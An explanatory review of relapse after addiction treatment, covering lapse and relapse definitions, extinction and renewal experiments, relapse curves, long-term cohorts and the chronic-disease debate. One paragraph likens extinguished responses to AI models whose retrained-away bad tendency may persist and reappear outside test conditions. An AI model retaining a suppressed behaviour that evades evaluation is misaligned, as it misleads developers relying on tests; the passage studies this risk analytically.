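# Relapse after addiction treatment: cues, stress, old settings, and the comparison with retrained AI models

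## What counts as relapse, and the learning terms needed to explain it

In addiction medicine, relapse is a return to regular or harmful drug use by someone who had stopped. *Relapse prevention for addictive behaviors* (Hendershot, Witkiewitz and colleagues, 2011) describes it as the most common outcome of attempts to change an addictive behaviour. Clinicians study relapse by following patients after treatment and recording who uses drugs again. Experimental psychologists study something similar in animals. They train an animal to work for a reward, get it to stop, and then observe what makes it start again. Clinicians and psychologists use many of the same terms, but not always in the same sense.

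Suppose a man enters a residential clinic for his drinking, stays six weeks without drinking, and goes home. In his third week at home, a neighbour invites him in and he drinks two half-litre bottles of beer, about 40 grams of pure alcohol. He drinks nothing more for the rest of the month. Has he relapsed?

### Lapse, relapse and remission

He came to the clinic because of addiction. The *Glossary of Addiction* (2021), from the American Society of Addiction Medicine (ASAM), defines addiction as a "treatable, chronic medical disease" involving brain circuits, genes, environment and life experience. Not everyone accepts the word "disease", but the core of the idea is compulsive use that continues despite harm. To diagnose alcohol use disorder, clinicians use a checklist of eleven criteria in DSM-5, the American psychiatric manual, including failed attempts to cut down and drinking where it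 is physically dangerous. Abstinence means no use at all, and the man had managed about eight weeks of it.

His two beers are a lapse, a single episode of use after a period of abstinence. A relapse would be a return to regular or harmful drinking. *The Need to Distinguish between "Lapse" and "Relapse"* (Brown, 2025) describes an opioid study in which Greenwald made a similar distinction, defining a lapse as "first use" and a relapse as "regular opioid use". Hendershot and colleagues compare a lapse to a fork in the road, because the person may go on to a full relapse or correct the slip and return to abstinence.

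Many studies ignore the distinction, and researchers have not agreed on a rule for counting relapse. *Examining circadian rhythm dysregulation using actigraphy among treatment-seeking individuals* put anyone who drank any alcohol during a 28-day follow-up in the relapse group, which would include the man. He would also count as relapsed under *Facial expression analysis and machine learning for objective assessment of alcohol craving*, a plan for following patients after six weeks of inpatient treatment, where 25 grams of alcohol on one occasion is enough. But *Effects of depressive symptoms and peripheral DAT methylation on neural reactivity* would have counted him as abstinent. It required drinking on at least three days in a row for relapse, and counted patients as abstinent if they ended a shorter lapse themselves without further bad consequences.

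He also would not have counted as relapsed in an early trial of naltrexone, a medicine for alcohol dependence. According to *Naltrexone and the Treatment of Alcohol Dependence*, Volpicelli and colleagues counted a relapse if a patient had five or more drinks on one occasion, arrived for treatment legally drunk, or drank five or more times in a week. This threshold had some justification, since none of the patients who drank but stayed below it had any alcohol-related problems. A rule that counts any drink as a relapse has the advantage of leaving little to interpretation.

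A study can also report several measures of relapse instead of choosing one. For *Cue reactivity and its relation to craving and relapse in alcohol dependence*, researchers telephoned patients after discharge and recorded the time to the first drink, the number of drinking days, the time to the first binge, the number of binge days, and whether the patients thought their drinking was a problem. Most studies report less than this, and the definition they choose can change the measured relapse rate even when patients drink the same amount. Different definitions also make studies harder to compare. *Does Attentional Bias Predict Relapse in Addiction?*, a systematic review, covers four studies that counted any use as a relapse and another that counted only a binge. A factor that "predicts relapse" across such studies may therefore be predicting lapses in some and heavy drinking in others.

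Remission is a sustained period in which a person no longer meets the criteria for addiction. *Defining Recovery From Alcohol Use Disorder* gives a research definition from the US National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism. It requires that the person meet none of the DSM-5 criteria, except that craving may persist. Remission is "initial" for up to three months, "early" up to a year, "sustained" up to five years and "stable" after that. DSM-5 itself recognises early remission only from three months.

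Having a drink is not one of the eleven criteria, so the man who drank two beers may be in initial remission even if a researcher with a strict rule counts him as a treatment failure. Craving does not rule out remission either, so someone who never drinks but longs for alcohol every day may also be in remission.

### Cue, context, stress and a first dose

The man might say he drank because he saw the beer and wanted it, because he was back in the old street, because he had had a terrible week, or because he had the first one and then wanted more. People call all of these triggers. Experimenters treat them separately because each requires a different laboratory manipulation, and *The Winding Road to Relapse* (2018) does the same in its review of the animal work.

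A cue is a specific stimulus that has regularly accompanied drug use, such as the bottle or the hiss of the cap. A context is the wider setting: the neighbour's kitchen, a Friday evening, the usual company. Stress can trigger relapse even if its source has never been associated with the drug. For a person, the source might be a letter from the bank. In rats, experimenters use a mild electric shock to the feet or an injection of yohimbine, a drug that produces anxiety. A first dose of the drug, such as a drink of alcohol, can also trigger relapse. The laboratory equivalent is a priming dose, a small injection of the drug the animal used to take.

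A drug cue can reward an action or signal that the drug is available. If a light came on with every infusion of cocaine, a rat will later press a lever just to turn on the light, even when no cocaine follows. The light comes after the press and acts as a small reward for it. A different light might come on only during periods when pressing delivers the drug. This light comes before the press and signals that the drug is available, much as a lit bar window does for alcohol. Contexts can also signal availability.

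The types of trigger overlap more than their definitions suggest. Bouton, Westbrook and colleagues (2006), in *Contextual and Temporal Modulation of Extinction*, count drug states, emotions, recent events and the passage of time as contexts. They cite an experiment in which rats lost their fear of a signal while on a tranquilliser and feared it again when sober. If being drugged can be a context, then one beer might lead to another partly because being slightly drunk returns the man to a familiar context. The idea fits stress less well. Lay and Khoo (2021), in *Associative processes in addiction relapse models*, point out that in the usual experiment the animal encounters the stressor only after it has stopped seeking the drug, so stress cannot be returning it to the state in which it learned to take the drug.

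### Extinction, and how an extinguished response returns

Extinction is the decline of a learned response when its usual reward or outcome no longer follows. Bouton, Todd and colleagues (2011), in *Renewal after the extinction of free operant behavior*, showed this decline and its limits by training 32 hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets. One kind of chamber had black diagonal stripes and smelled of pine cleaner, and the other was plain and smelled of lemon. Each rat learned to press in one chamber (A) over five daily half-hour sessions. Then the pellets stopped. Half the rats had four more sessions in A and half had them in the other chamber (B), and pressing declined in both groups. On the last day, every rat spent ten minutes in each chamber with the lever available but no pellets.

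The rats that had learned to press in A and stopped in B pressed more than ten times as much back in A as in B. This is renewal, the return of an extinguished response outside the context of extinction, and psychologists call the arrangement ABA after its sequence of settings. The rats that had learned and stopped in A also pressed 67% more when they moved to B, although pressing had never earned them anything there. All 32 rats pressed more outside the chamber where they had stopped. So leaving the place of extinction is enough to bring back some of the behaviour, though much less than returning to the place of learning does.

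Some of that tenfold jump probably has little to do with extinction. The rats that moved to B when the pellets stopped pressed less there than the rats that stayed in A, which suggests that A was a better setting for pressing. The smaller renewal effect in the rats that moved from A to B for the test doesn't have this problem. In a second experiment, that effect was no weaker in rats given twelve extinction sessions instead of four.

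An extinguished response can also return after time passes, as it can after a change of chamber. This is called spontaneous recovery. In *Conditioned Reflexes*, Pavlov (1927) described a lecture demonstration with a dog that salivated to a metronome because food had regularly followed the sound. He ran the metronome for 30 seconds every two minutes, without feeding the dog, until the dog gave only 3 drops of saliva. When he tried again 23 minutes later, the dog gave 6 drops and began salivating after 5 seconds instead of 13. The demonstration involved only one dog and extinction was incomplete, but other researchers have since found spontaneous recovery in many kinds of experiment, with more recovery after longer gaps.

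Reinstatement has two meanings, which causes confusion. In conditioning research, it is the return of an extinguished response after the animal encounters the original outcome again without the signal that predicted it. Lay and Khoo describe a 1979 experiment by Bouton and Bolles in which rats that had lost their fear of a signal became afraid of it again after new shocks, but only if the shocks came in the chamber where the rats were tested. Since the 1970s, addiction researchers have used the word more loosely for the return of extinguished drug seeking after a small dose, a cue or a stressor, and for the laboratory procedure that tests for it. Some also call renewal "context-induced reinstatement".

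In rapid reacquisition, the reward itself becomes available again and the animal takes up the old behaviour faster than it first learned it. *Renewal and reacquisition of substance-associated relapse* (Rodríguez-Lausell, Goold and colleagues, 2026) reviews an alcohol experiment in which rats with and without a history of extinction responded about equally over the whole session once alcohol was available again, because extinction had slowed responding only early in the session. In the example of the man at his neighbour's table, this finding is more relevant to his second bottle than to his first.

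Bouton and colleagues offer an explanation in their 2006 review. The animal had experienced rewarded trials in runs, so a single reward reminds it of the period when rewards were normal. They tested this idea by including occasional rewarded trials in extinction, so that rewards were no longer associated only with the earlier period. The response then came back more slowly.

In a related effect called resurgence, an animal that has learned to do something else for a reward goes back to the old behaviour when that reward stops too. Lay and Khoo see a parallel in programmes that give patients incentives for staying abstinent, where some people return to drug use after the incentives end.

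These results suggest that extinction does not erase what the animal learned. The rat pressed when it was put back in chamber A, even though a rat that had lost the learning would have needed pellets to learn again. Pavlov's dog recovered with rest alone, and Pavlov also concluded that extinction inhibits the reflex rather than destroying it. He ruled out tired salivary glands, because they keep secreting for as long as food follows the signal. Reinstatement and rapid reacquisition are weaker evidence on their own, because the reward often comes back and the animal may be learning afresh. In those cases, the important evidence is how quickly the response returns.

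The usual view now is that extinction adds new learning that competes with the old, and that the setting helps decide which governs behaviour. Bouton and colleagues report that a brief signal from the extinction sessions, presented again just before the test, reduces both renewal and spontaneous recovery. This is what one would expect if the animal still had the newer learning and needed a reminder of it.

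The old learning may not survive whole. Renewed responding stays below the level seen in animals that never went through extinction, so some of the effect of extinction either carries over between settings or never depended on the setting. Lay and Khoo also mention researchers who think extinction may erase part of the original learning but accept that the rest survives.

Pavlov also noticed that extinction could continue "beyond the zero". When unrewarded trials went on after a dog had stopped salivating, the reflex took longer to recover. Two dogs that both produced no saliva when tested could therefore still differ in how soon the response would return.

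Developers of AI models face a similar problem when they retrain a model to remove a bad tendency and their tests then show no sign of it. The tendency may be gone, or it may still appear under conditions unlike those of the retraining and the tests. Relapse researchers have long studied this ambiguity in animals and people, although a similar pattern in an AI model could have quite different causes.

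The human comparison also has a gap, because the man in the clinic did not go through extinction. That would have required him to drink beer and find that it no longer had its effect, and he had no beer. Lay and Khoo insist that drug seeking after abstinence alone is not recovery from extinction. Rodríguez-Lausell and colleagues draw the distinction less strictly. They liken a return home after forced abstinence to the ABA experiment, and they hold that neither abstinence nor extinction erases memories of the drug. They may well be right about the outcome, but the explanation need not be the same. A rat in chamber B learns that pressing is no longer rewarded. Six weeks without alcohol taught the man nothing similar about beer, so when he sat down in his neighbour's kitchen, there may have been no newer learning for the old setting to override.

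## How many people relapse, and when

A common estimate is that 40–60% of patients go back to using drugs within a year of treatment. The usual source is *Drug Dependence, a Chronic Medical Illness* (McLellan, Lewis and colleagues, 2000), which argues that doctors and insurers should handle addiction as they handle asthma or high blood pressure. McLellan and colleagues cited three earlier publications for the range, in one sentence of their introduction, and did not calculate it themselves. They described the outcome as a return to "active substance use" without saying how much use that meant, so it is unclear whether the man who drank two beers at his neighbour's table would count towards the 40–60%.

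The measured relapse rate also depends on when the counting starts. *Modelling continuous abstinence rates over time from clinical trials of pharmacological interventions* (Jackson, McGowan and colleagues, 2019) combined 43 trials of medicines for stopping smoking, each with 12 weeks of treatment. A year after the quit date, 8.3% of smokers on placebo and 22.5% of those on varenicline, the most successful medicine, had stayed abstinent throughout, so 78–92% had not. Among smokers who were still abstinent when treatment ended, 35–44% did not stay abstinent for the full year. The same trials can therefore give a failure rate far above McLellan's range or close to it.

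A clinic that counts relapses only from discharge misses those that happen during treatment. Senn (2022), in *What is the relapse risk during treatment*, cites Swiss figures in which 40% of inpatients in relapse-prevention treatment drank before it ended. A year after treatment, about 40.5% of former inpatients reported being abstinent.

Researchers must also decide how to count patients they cannot reach. *Family intervention therapy in alcohol dependence syndrome* counted any patient with missing data as not abstinent. If a patient reported drinking at one visit, the study counted the whole period since the previous visit as relapse, and it acknowledges that this exaggerates how long relapses last. Leaving out missing patients would probably understate relapse, since people who have gone back to heavy drinking are harder to find.

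Studies still differ in how they measure relapse. In *Risk and protective factors for relapse after residential substance use treatment*, Naeem, Rasheed and Ali (2026) collected 61 studies with 18,693 participants. Some relied on patients' own reports, some on urine or breath tests, and some on readmission to treatment or hospital, while others combined several measures. A urine test can catch a single lapse, but counting readmissions misses anyone who relapses and doesn't return for care. Naeem and colleagues cite earlier work that found relapse rates of more than 60% in the first year, and up to 94% in some groups of US veterans, but their own analysis pools risk factors rather than relapse rates.

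Naeem and colleagues' list of definitions is more useful than their pooled results, some of which mean very little. For the effect of longer treatment, I², the share of the variation between studies' results that chance does not explain, was 99.2%. In one study, the long-stay and short-stay groups differed by more than ten standard deviations, and a data error seems more plausible than a treatment effect that large. The paper also presents the same risk ratio, 0.61, once as the effect of completing treatment and once as the effect of perceived drug availability.

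Comparisons between drugs are weak for the same reason. Naeem and colleagues found signs of lower abstinence after 6–12 months in studies of heroin than in studies of alcohol, but none of the studies compared drugs within a single framework. *Difference in long-term relapse rates between youths with ketamine use* directly compares ketamine and stimulant users in a cohort of 135 young people, in which 34.8% of the ketamine users and 60.5% of the stimulant users relapsed. After adjustment for other differences, the stimulant users' hazard, meaning the chance of relapsing in the next interval among those still abstinent, was 1.86 times that of the ketamine users. The cohort included only 43 stimulant users, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.06 to 3.28.

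### The relapse curve

Relapse rates are easier to interpret when researchers also report the timing. Hunt, Barnett and Branch (1971), in *Relapse rates in addiction programs*, plotted the share of treated people still abstinent against the time since treatment, which gives what researchers now call a relapse curve. The curves for heroin, tobacco and alcohol looked much alike over the first year. Each fell steeply and then levelled off. (A person usually leaves such a curve at the first use, so it often shows lapses as well as relapses.)

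Hunt and colleagues explained the shared shape of the relapse curves by learning, which also tends to bring fast change at first and slower change later. If they were right, something develops in each person over the weeks, in much the same way whatever the drug.

But a levelling curve is weak evidence that the risk of relapse has changed. Suppose 1,000 people each have a constant 10% chance of relapsing every week. In week 1, 100 of them relapse. In week 2, 90 do, and by week 13 only 28 do, because fewer people are left to relapse. The curve levels off even though anyone still abstinent is as likely to relapse as in the first week. Evidence of a change would have to come from the hazard, the chance of relapse among people still abstinent, which stays at 10% in this example.

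In real groups the hazard usually does fall, but the fall has more than one possible explanation. Sutton pointed out in *Interpreting Relapse Curves* (1979) that a relapse curve is a survival curve, a record of how many members of a group have not yet had some event, and that any survival curve can have this shape. Each person's risk may decline over time, or the people at highest risk may relapse early, so that those who remain are increasingly people who were never at much risk.

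A worked example shows how strong this selection can be. Let 70% of a group have a 20% chance of relapsing each week and the other 30% a 1% chance, with no change in anyone's risk. The hazard for the whole group in week n is the number expected to relapse that week divided by the number still abstinent at its start:

(0.7 × 0.8ⁿ⁻¹ × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ × 0.01) ÷ (0.7 × 0.8ⁿ⁻¹ + 0.3 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹)

| Week | Still abstinent at the start of the week | High-risk people among them | Group's hazard that week |
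|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 70% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 57.5% | 49.9% | 10.5% |
| 9 | 39.4% | 29.8% | 6.7% |
| 13 | 31.4% | 15.3% | 3.9% |

The mixed group's hazard falls by almost three quarters, from 14.3% in week 1 to 3.9% in week 13, although no one's own risk has fallen. A group of identical people whose own risk did fall through the same values would have exactly the same relapse curve, so a researcher could not tell the two groups apart from their curves, however precisely they were drawn.

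### What would separate the two explanations

If a clinic could keep everyone in both groups abstinent for 12 weeks, their relapse hazards on release would differ. The mixed group would still include all its high-risk people, because nobody would have relapsed, so its hazard would be 14.3%. In the other group, where time spent abstinent lowers everyone's risk, the hazard would be 3.9%. Researchers could in principle randomly assign patients to shorter or longer periods of protected abstinence and compare what happened afterwards.

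Trials of medicines come fairly close to this. Jackson's figures imply that about 40% of smokers on varenicline and 15% of those on placebo were abstinent when treatment ended. If varenicline only postponed relapse, the 40% should have included many high-risk smokers who would already have relapsed on placebo, and many of them should have relapsed once the tablets stopped. Jackson and colleagues mention an earlier synthesis in which smokers coming off varenicline relapsed faster than the placebo group up to week 24, but the difference had disappeared by week 52. In their own data, 55.9% of the varenicline abstainers and 56.5% of the placebo abstainers stayed abstinent for the year.

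This is some evidence that selection isn't the whole explanation, since many more people reached week 12 without smoking on varenicline, and they did about as well afterwards. But varenicline may have effects that last after people stop taking it, and stopping may itself raise the risk of relapse for a while. The comparison also covers only people who weren't smoking at week 12, and they weren't randomly assigned to that group.

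Another good test would be to follow the same people through repeated attempts to quit. If risk is a stable personal trait, someone who relapsed within days last time should tend to do so again. If weeks of abstinence lower risk, the hazard should fall within each attempt, even among people with similar histories of relapse. Researchers can also measure likely causes of relapse, such as the severity of addiction, before people quit, and check whether the hazard still falls among people who started out alike. This works only to the extent that the measurements capture the differences that affect relapse.

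According to the Recovery Research Institute's *Characterizing Recovery From Opioid Dependence Among Adult Males*, a study of 471 heroin-dependent men found that those with jobs and less severe drug use stayed abstinent longer, while demographic factors made no clear difference. This is consistent with selection, but a man may also find a job after he stops using heroin, and the job could then lower his risk of relapse.

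Dekimpe and colleagues (1998), in *Long-Run Abstinence After Narcotics Abuse*, used the histories of more than 800 narcotics users to model relapse after methadone treatment. Their model accounted for differences between people and estimated each person's chance of ever relapsing separately from how soon a relapse would come. They found that short-term success did not automatically lead to lasting abstinence. Such a model is useful for identifying people who need aftercare, but it cannot show that someone will never relapse, because a person who has not relapsed by the last interview might still do so the following year.

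### Does one curve fit everyone?

Hunt's curves were for people who had been through treatment. In *Shape of the relapse curve and long-term abstinence among untreated smokers*, Hughes and colleagues (2004) looked for curves from smokers who quit on their own or were untreated controls, and found only eight. Most relapses came within the first eight days. Only 3–5% of people who quit on their own were still abstinent 6–12 months after a given attempt. The curves differed in shape even after they adjusted for differences in the final outcome, and the data were too few and too varied to combine.

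Kirshenbaum, Olsen and Bickel (2009), in *A quantitative review of the ubiquitous relapse curve*, reached a different conclusion from 20 studies of alcohol and tobacco treatment. They tried several mathematical functions and found that one, the log-logistic, fitted best and that the basic shape was uniform. In this function, the share still abstinent at time t is

S(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/m)ᵇ)

where m is the time by which half the group has relapsed and b sets how quickly the rest follow. If m is one month and b is 1, half the group is abstinent after one month, a quarter after three and about 8% after a year. With these values the hazard falls steadily from the start.

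Kirshenbaum and colleagues suggested that accumulated time abstinent might shape the curve for every drug and treatment. Their result does not show this, because selection can produce the same function. When b is 1, a group of people whose individual risks never change will follow it exactly if those risks are exponentially distributed, with many people at low risk and progressively fewer at higher risks. The function therefore describes the group well, but its good fit does not resolve Sutton's objection.

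Functions other than the log-logistic also work. Jackson and colleagues compared four other types and found that a power function fitted best for placebo, nicotine replacement and bupropion, and a logarithmic function for varenicline. These results conflict less with the log-logistic than they seem to, because the later part of a log-logistic curve is very close to a power function. Across the treatment studies, relapse is fastest early and then slows down. In Jackson's trials it was fastest in the first three or four weeks.

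### After the first drink

Zywiak, Kenna and Westerberg (2011), in *Beyond the Ubiquitous Relapse Curve*, object that a relapse curve treats someone who has a single drink one month after treatment and then abstains for 11 months the same as someone who starts drinking a case of beer every day. They reanalysed interviews with 550 people from American alcohol programmes and classified each person as abstinent, drinking lightly or moderately, drinking heavily, or drinking very heavily in each of 13 four-week "months". Heavy drinking meant at least four drinks in a day for women and five for men, and very heavy drinking meant at least twice that.

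The group's time to first drink followed the familiar curve, and only 26% stayed abstinent for the whole period. But 57% were abstinent in the last month with data, so roughly two in five of those who drank at some point had stopped again by then. Of the 90 people who changed drinking state exactly twice, 57% went from abstinence to very heavy drinking and back.

Abstinence and very heavy drinking were both fairly stable. From one month to the next, 79–89% of abstinent people stayed abstinent and 70–78% of very heavy drinkers kept drinking very heavily. Only 36% of light or moderate drinkers stayed at that level, while 31% returned to abstinence and the remaining third moved up to heavy or very heavy drinking. The man with his two beers would have been in this group that month. Heavy drinkers were more likely to move up to very heavy drinking (32%) than to stop (16%).

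Zywiak and colleagues also liken drinking to earthquakes and other complex systems, because they think the number of people who changed state a given number of times follows a power function. Their analysis does not support this. The logarithm of the number of people fell in a roughly straight line as the number of changes rose, which describes an exponential decline. A power function would produce a straight line if the number of changes were also on a logarithmic scale. Their monthly figures are the more valuable part of the paper and do not depend on the comparison with earthquakes.

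### Relapse after years of abstinence

Most of these studies end after a year, when the curve is still falling slowly. *A 33-Year Follow-up of Narcotics Addicts* (Hser, Hoffman and colleagues, 2001) followed 581 men who had entered a compulsory programme for heroin-dependent offenders in California between 1962 and 1964. Interviewers met the surviving men about once a decade. By 1996–97, 284 men had died, and the interviewers reached 242 of the rest, at an average age of 57.

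Hser and colleagues sorted these men by how long they had been abstinent at the previous interview, in 1985–86, and checked whether they were abstinent about ten years later:

| Status in 1985–86 | Number of men | Abstinent in 1996–97 |
|---|---|---|
| Using heroin | 85 | 15.3% |
| Abstinent for up to 5 years | 66 | 16.7% |
| Abstinent for 6–15 years | 36 | 75.0% |
| Abstinent for more than 15 years | 34 | 72.2% |

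Men who had stopped within the previous five years did hardly better than men who were still using. Men who had stopped for longer than five years did much better, but their prospects did not keep improving with time. Of the 34 men with more than 15 years of abstinence, about a quarter (nine or ten men) were no longer abstinent at the last interview. The exact count is unclear because no whole number of men out of 34 gives the published 72.2% still abstinent, so one of the published figures must be slightly wrong. The group is small, but it shows that heroin users can relapse after abstaining for longer than many people ever use drugs.

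Either of Sutton's explanations could account for the jump at five years. Several years without heroin may have made the men less likely to relapse, through new jobs and new friends or through changes in the brain. Or most of the men at high risk may have relapsed before reaching five years.

The table also leaves out men who relapsed and died before 1996–97, so the true relapse rate after long abstinence may have been higher. Heroin overdoses killed 45 of the men. The men's own reports were imperfect but fairly reliable. At the last interview, 9.7% of those who gave a urine sample denied using heroin but tested positive.

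Other long studies of heroin users found similarly slow progress. Vaillant (1973), in *A 20 Year Follow Up of New York Narcotic Addicts*, traced 100 people and found that few had recovered without treatment. He thought even a 20% success rate after a single treatment might be satisfactory. If each treatment worked for 20% of those still using, almost half would have stopped after three treatments. But repeating the treatment would achieve much less if the same people kept failing because their risk was higher all along.

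Researchers in Amsterdam followed 899 people with a history of addiction to heroin, cocaine or amphetamines, most of them recruited at methadone services. *Long-term outcome of chronic drug use* (2005) estimates that at least 27% had died within 20 years of starting regular use.

The people in these cohorts had already come into contact with courts or treatment services. In population surveys, which also include people who never sought treatment, remission rates differ widely between drugs. Hser and colleagues note that their results look much worse than Vaillant's later findings on alcohol, where relapse was rare after five years of abstinence. Their sample consisted of male offenders from one state who began using heroin in the mid-twentieth century, so the difference may be due as much to who the men were as to the drug.

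## Whether addiction is a chronic relapsing disease

*Addiction and the Brain-Disease Fallacy* (Satel and Lilienfeld, 2014) reports that the US National Institute on Drug Abuse officially describes addiction as a "chronic and relapsing brain disease". This description contains two claims, that addiction is a disease and that it is chronic in the people who have it. Clinicians often add a practical claim, that patients need continuing care. These claims can be true or false independently, but much of the dispute arises because people treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

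### The comparison with diabetes, hypertension and asthma

McLellan and colleagues made the best-known case for long-term care in 2000, when they compared addiction with type 2 diabetes, high blood pressure and asthma. They began with heritability, the share of the variation in a trait across a population that is associated with genetic differences. Researchers estimate it by comparing identical and non-identical twins. The estimates for addiction range from 0.34 for heroin in men to 0.61 for cigarettes. They overlap with those for high blood pressure and asthma but are lower than the estimate for type 2 diabetes, which is about 0.80.

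The heritability of addiction does not show that it is a disease. Heyman (2013) points out in *Addiction and Choice* that identical twins are also more alike than other twins in their religious and political beliefs, even when they grow up apart. Heilig, MacKillop and colleagues (2021) answer in *Addiction as a brain disease revised* that genes, like anatomy, can shape normal traits and still contribute to disease. They are right, but this shows only that heritability is compatible with disease.

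McLellan and colleagues then considered personal choice. People choose to try a drug, but they also choose how much salt to eat, and salt contributes to one form of hypertension in men who have inherited a sensitivity to it. Genes also affect what happens after the choice. People with two copies of one gene variant flush so unpleasantly when they drink that almost none become alcoholics. Their argument is a good answer to anyone who would deny patients treatment because they brought the illness on themselves.

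The next premise was that drug use causes lasting changes in the body. Former cocaine users still had impairments in the brain's reward-related dopamine system three months after their last use. McLellan and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knew how much drug use caused such changes or whether they ever disappeared. More recently, *Beyond the brain circuit* (İçer, 2026) reports that brain volume and connectivity partly return to normal in people who stay abstinent.

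Finally, they compared how well patients followed treatment and how often their illness came back:

| Illness | Heritability | Patients who fully take their medication | Recurrence or relapse within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes | about 0.80 | not given | not given |
| Type 1 diabetes | 0.30–0.55 | under 60% | 30–50% |
| Hypertension | 0.25–0.50 | under 40% | about 50–70% |
| Asthma (adults) | 0.36–0.70 | under 40% | about 50–70% |
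| Addiction | 0.34–0.61 | not given | 40–60% |

They concluded from these similarities that doctors should treat addiction with long-term medication and monitoring, and that insurers should not limit the number of visits. They acknowledged that an analogy cannot prove addiction is a chronic illness.

The table lacks figures that the argument needs. The abstract describes a comparison with type 2 diabetes, but the adherence and recurrence figures are for type 1. McLellan and colleagues also conclude that adherence is similar across the illnesses, but they give no percentage for addiction.

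### What came back, and who was still in treatment

McLellan and colleagues report similar recurrence rates for addiction and for diabetes, hypertension and asthma, but they counted different events. For the other three diseases, they counted patients whose symptoms returned badly enough to need more medical care. For addiction, they counted any return to active use. They also report that 40–60% of addiction patients were continuously abstinent a year after discharge, and that another 15–30% had not returned to dependent use, which leaves between 10% and 45% who had. If recurrence means a return of the illness itself, addiction patients did better than patients with hypertension or asthma.

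The addiction patients had also finished treatment. The other patients were apparently still under care. McLellan and colleagues do not say so directly, but they give recurrence "each year" for illnesses they describe as needing lifelong care, and one of their sources is titled *Dropout and relapse during diabetes care*. The comparison therefore appears to be between how well ongoing treatment controls an illness and how long the effects of finished treatment last.

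The addiction figure also covers only the first year after discharge, when relapse is most likely, while the other figures could apply to any year of a long illness. With so many differences, the similar percentages are weak evidence that addiction follows the same course as the other illnesses.

McLellan and colleagues used the fact that the addiction patients had left treatment as part of their argument. They imagined a 28-day rehabilitation programme for hypertension. Patients would receive counselling about diet and exercise, very few would get medication, and most would go home without further monitoring. Six to twelve months later, evaluators would count patients as successes only if their blood pressure had been normal the whole time.

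When a patient goes back to drugs after discharge, evaluators take it as a sign that the treatment failed. Doctors judge hypertension treatment differently. If blood pressure rises after a patient stops treatment, they conclude that the treatment was working and should continue.

The complaint about double standards is fair, but a return of symptoms doesn't show that a treatment worked unless the treatment was what made the patient better. For blood pressure medicines, researchers can check this by comparing treated and untreated patients. The man in the residential clinic had no beer there, so his lapse at home is equally compatible with therapy that helped while it lasted and therapy that did nothing.

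### Remission in population surveys

Studies of relapse after treatment leave out people who were never treated. Heyman (2013), in *Quitting Drugs*, included them by using four large American surveys, in which interviewers asked people from the general population about symptoms of addiction over their lifetime and in the past year. Heyman counted people as remitted if they had once met the criteria for dependence, the diagnostic term at the time, but not in the past year.

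By this measure, 76–83% of people who had ever been dependent on drugs were in remission in the three later surveys. The figure was 57% in the earliest survey, from the 1980s, which counted people as in remission only if they had no symptoms, while the later surveys allowed up to two. *Is Recovery from Cannabis Dependence Possible?* found that 72% of people in Canada with past cannabis dependence were in remission.

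The time to remission differed greatly between substances. These figures come from Heyman's analysis of data that Lopez-Quintero, Hasin and colleagues (2010), in *Probability and predictors of remission from lifetime nicotine, alcohol, cannabis, or cocaine*, drew from one of the surveys, NESARC:

| Substance | Years until half had remitted | Years until two-thirds had remitted | Still dependent decades later |
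|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine | 4 | 7 | about 5%, well into their 40s |
| Cannabis | 6 | about 9.5 | about 8%, well into their 50s |
| Alcohol | 16 | 27 | over 15%, well into their 60s |
| Cigarettes | 30 | 49 | not given |

The years run from the start of dependence, and the 9.5 years for cannabis is a calculation from Heyman's equation. He found that the share remitted after y years closely followed

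R(y) = A(1 − e⁻ʳʸ)

where A is the share who eventually remit and r sets the speed. For cocaine, A is 0.98 and r is 0.17, so each year about 16% of those still dependent and due to remit do so, however long they have been dependent.

Heyman takes this constant rate as evidence that drug-induced brain changes do not make dependent people less likely to quit. But if some people quit more easily than others, the group's rate should fall over time, as the relapse hazard did in the mixed group in the previous section. A constant rate suggests either that people hardly differ, which is implausible, or that each person becomes more likely to quit over the years, perhaps because of pressure from family and work. That pressure could hide any effect the brain changes have on quitting.

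The curves also don't show how many times people relapsed before their latest remission. Heyman counted only people who had stayed in remission from when they last stopped until the interview, so someone who quit and relapsed four times before stopping in year 16 would appear as a single remission. The surveys are good evidence that addiction doesn't usually last for life, but weaker evidence against repeated relapse. Alcohol dependence lasts 16 years in half of the people who develop it, which makes it chronic by most medical standards.

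### Why clinics see a different group

Satel and Lilienfeld attribute the belief in lifelong addiction partly to the "clinician's illusion", or generalising from the patients who keep coming back. For example, suppose that every year ten people in a town develop an addiction that lasts two years, and ten develop one that lasts twenty. At any time, about 20 people have the short kind and 200 the long kind. A doctor who sees a random sample of current cases will find that about 91% are long-lasting, although half the people who become addicted recover within two years.

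Cunningham and McCambridge (2012), in *Is alcohol dependence best viewed as a chronic relapsing disorder?*, note that patients are also more likely than other people with alcohol dependence to have mental health problems and to use other drugs. These problems may contribute to patients' relapses as much as the alcohol dependence does. Cunningham and McCambridge argue that most people who are ever dependent on alcohol never seek treatment, resolve the problem themselves and do not relapse repeatedly.

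How well the evidence supports them depends on what "resolve" means. Dawson, Grant and colleagues (2006), in *Recovery From DSM–IV Alcohol Dependence*, examined 4,422 people in NESARC who had been dependent on alcohol before the past year. Their status in the past year was:

| Status in the past year | Share |
|---|---|
| Still dependent | 25.0% |
| Partial remission, with some symptoms | 27.3% |
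| No symptoms, but drinking at risky levels | 11.8% |
| Low-risk drinking | 17.7% |
| Abstinent | 18.2% |

Only 25.5% had ever received treatment, even though Dawson and colleagues counted Alcoholics Anonymous as treatment. Their figures imply that about 57% of the whole group were no longer dependent and had never been treated, which supports Cunningham and McCambridge. But if recovery means abstinence or low-risk drinking without symptoms, only 24.4% had recovered without treatment.

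Surveys of this kind also miss people who have died, and those people were probably among the most severely ill. Dawson and colleagues acknowledge this. Heyman argues that too few people were missing to change his curves much. His argument is more plausible for cannabis than for heroin, because almost half the men in Hser's Californian cohort had died by the last follow-up.

### Unreliable diagnoses and severe cases

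Heilig and colleagues reply that some of the people who appear to have remitted may never have had a clear addiction. They cite a study in which trained interviewers asked people twice, five years apart, whether they had ever met the criteria for alcohol dependence. Anyone who had truly met them by the first interview should also have qualified at the second. Among those who qualified at the first interview, about 90% of the women and 95% of the men recruited from treatment units qualified again, but only about 30% of the women and 65% of the men in a community sample did. Severity was the best predictor of whether someone would qualify again.

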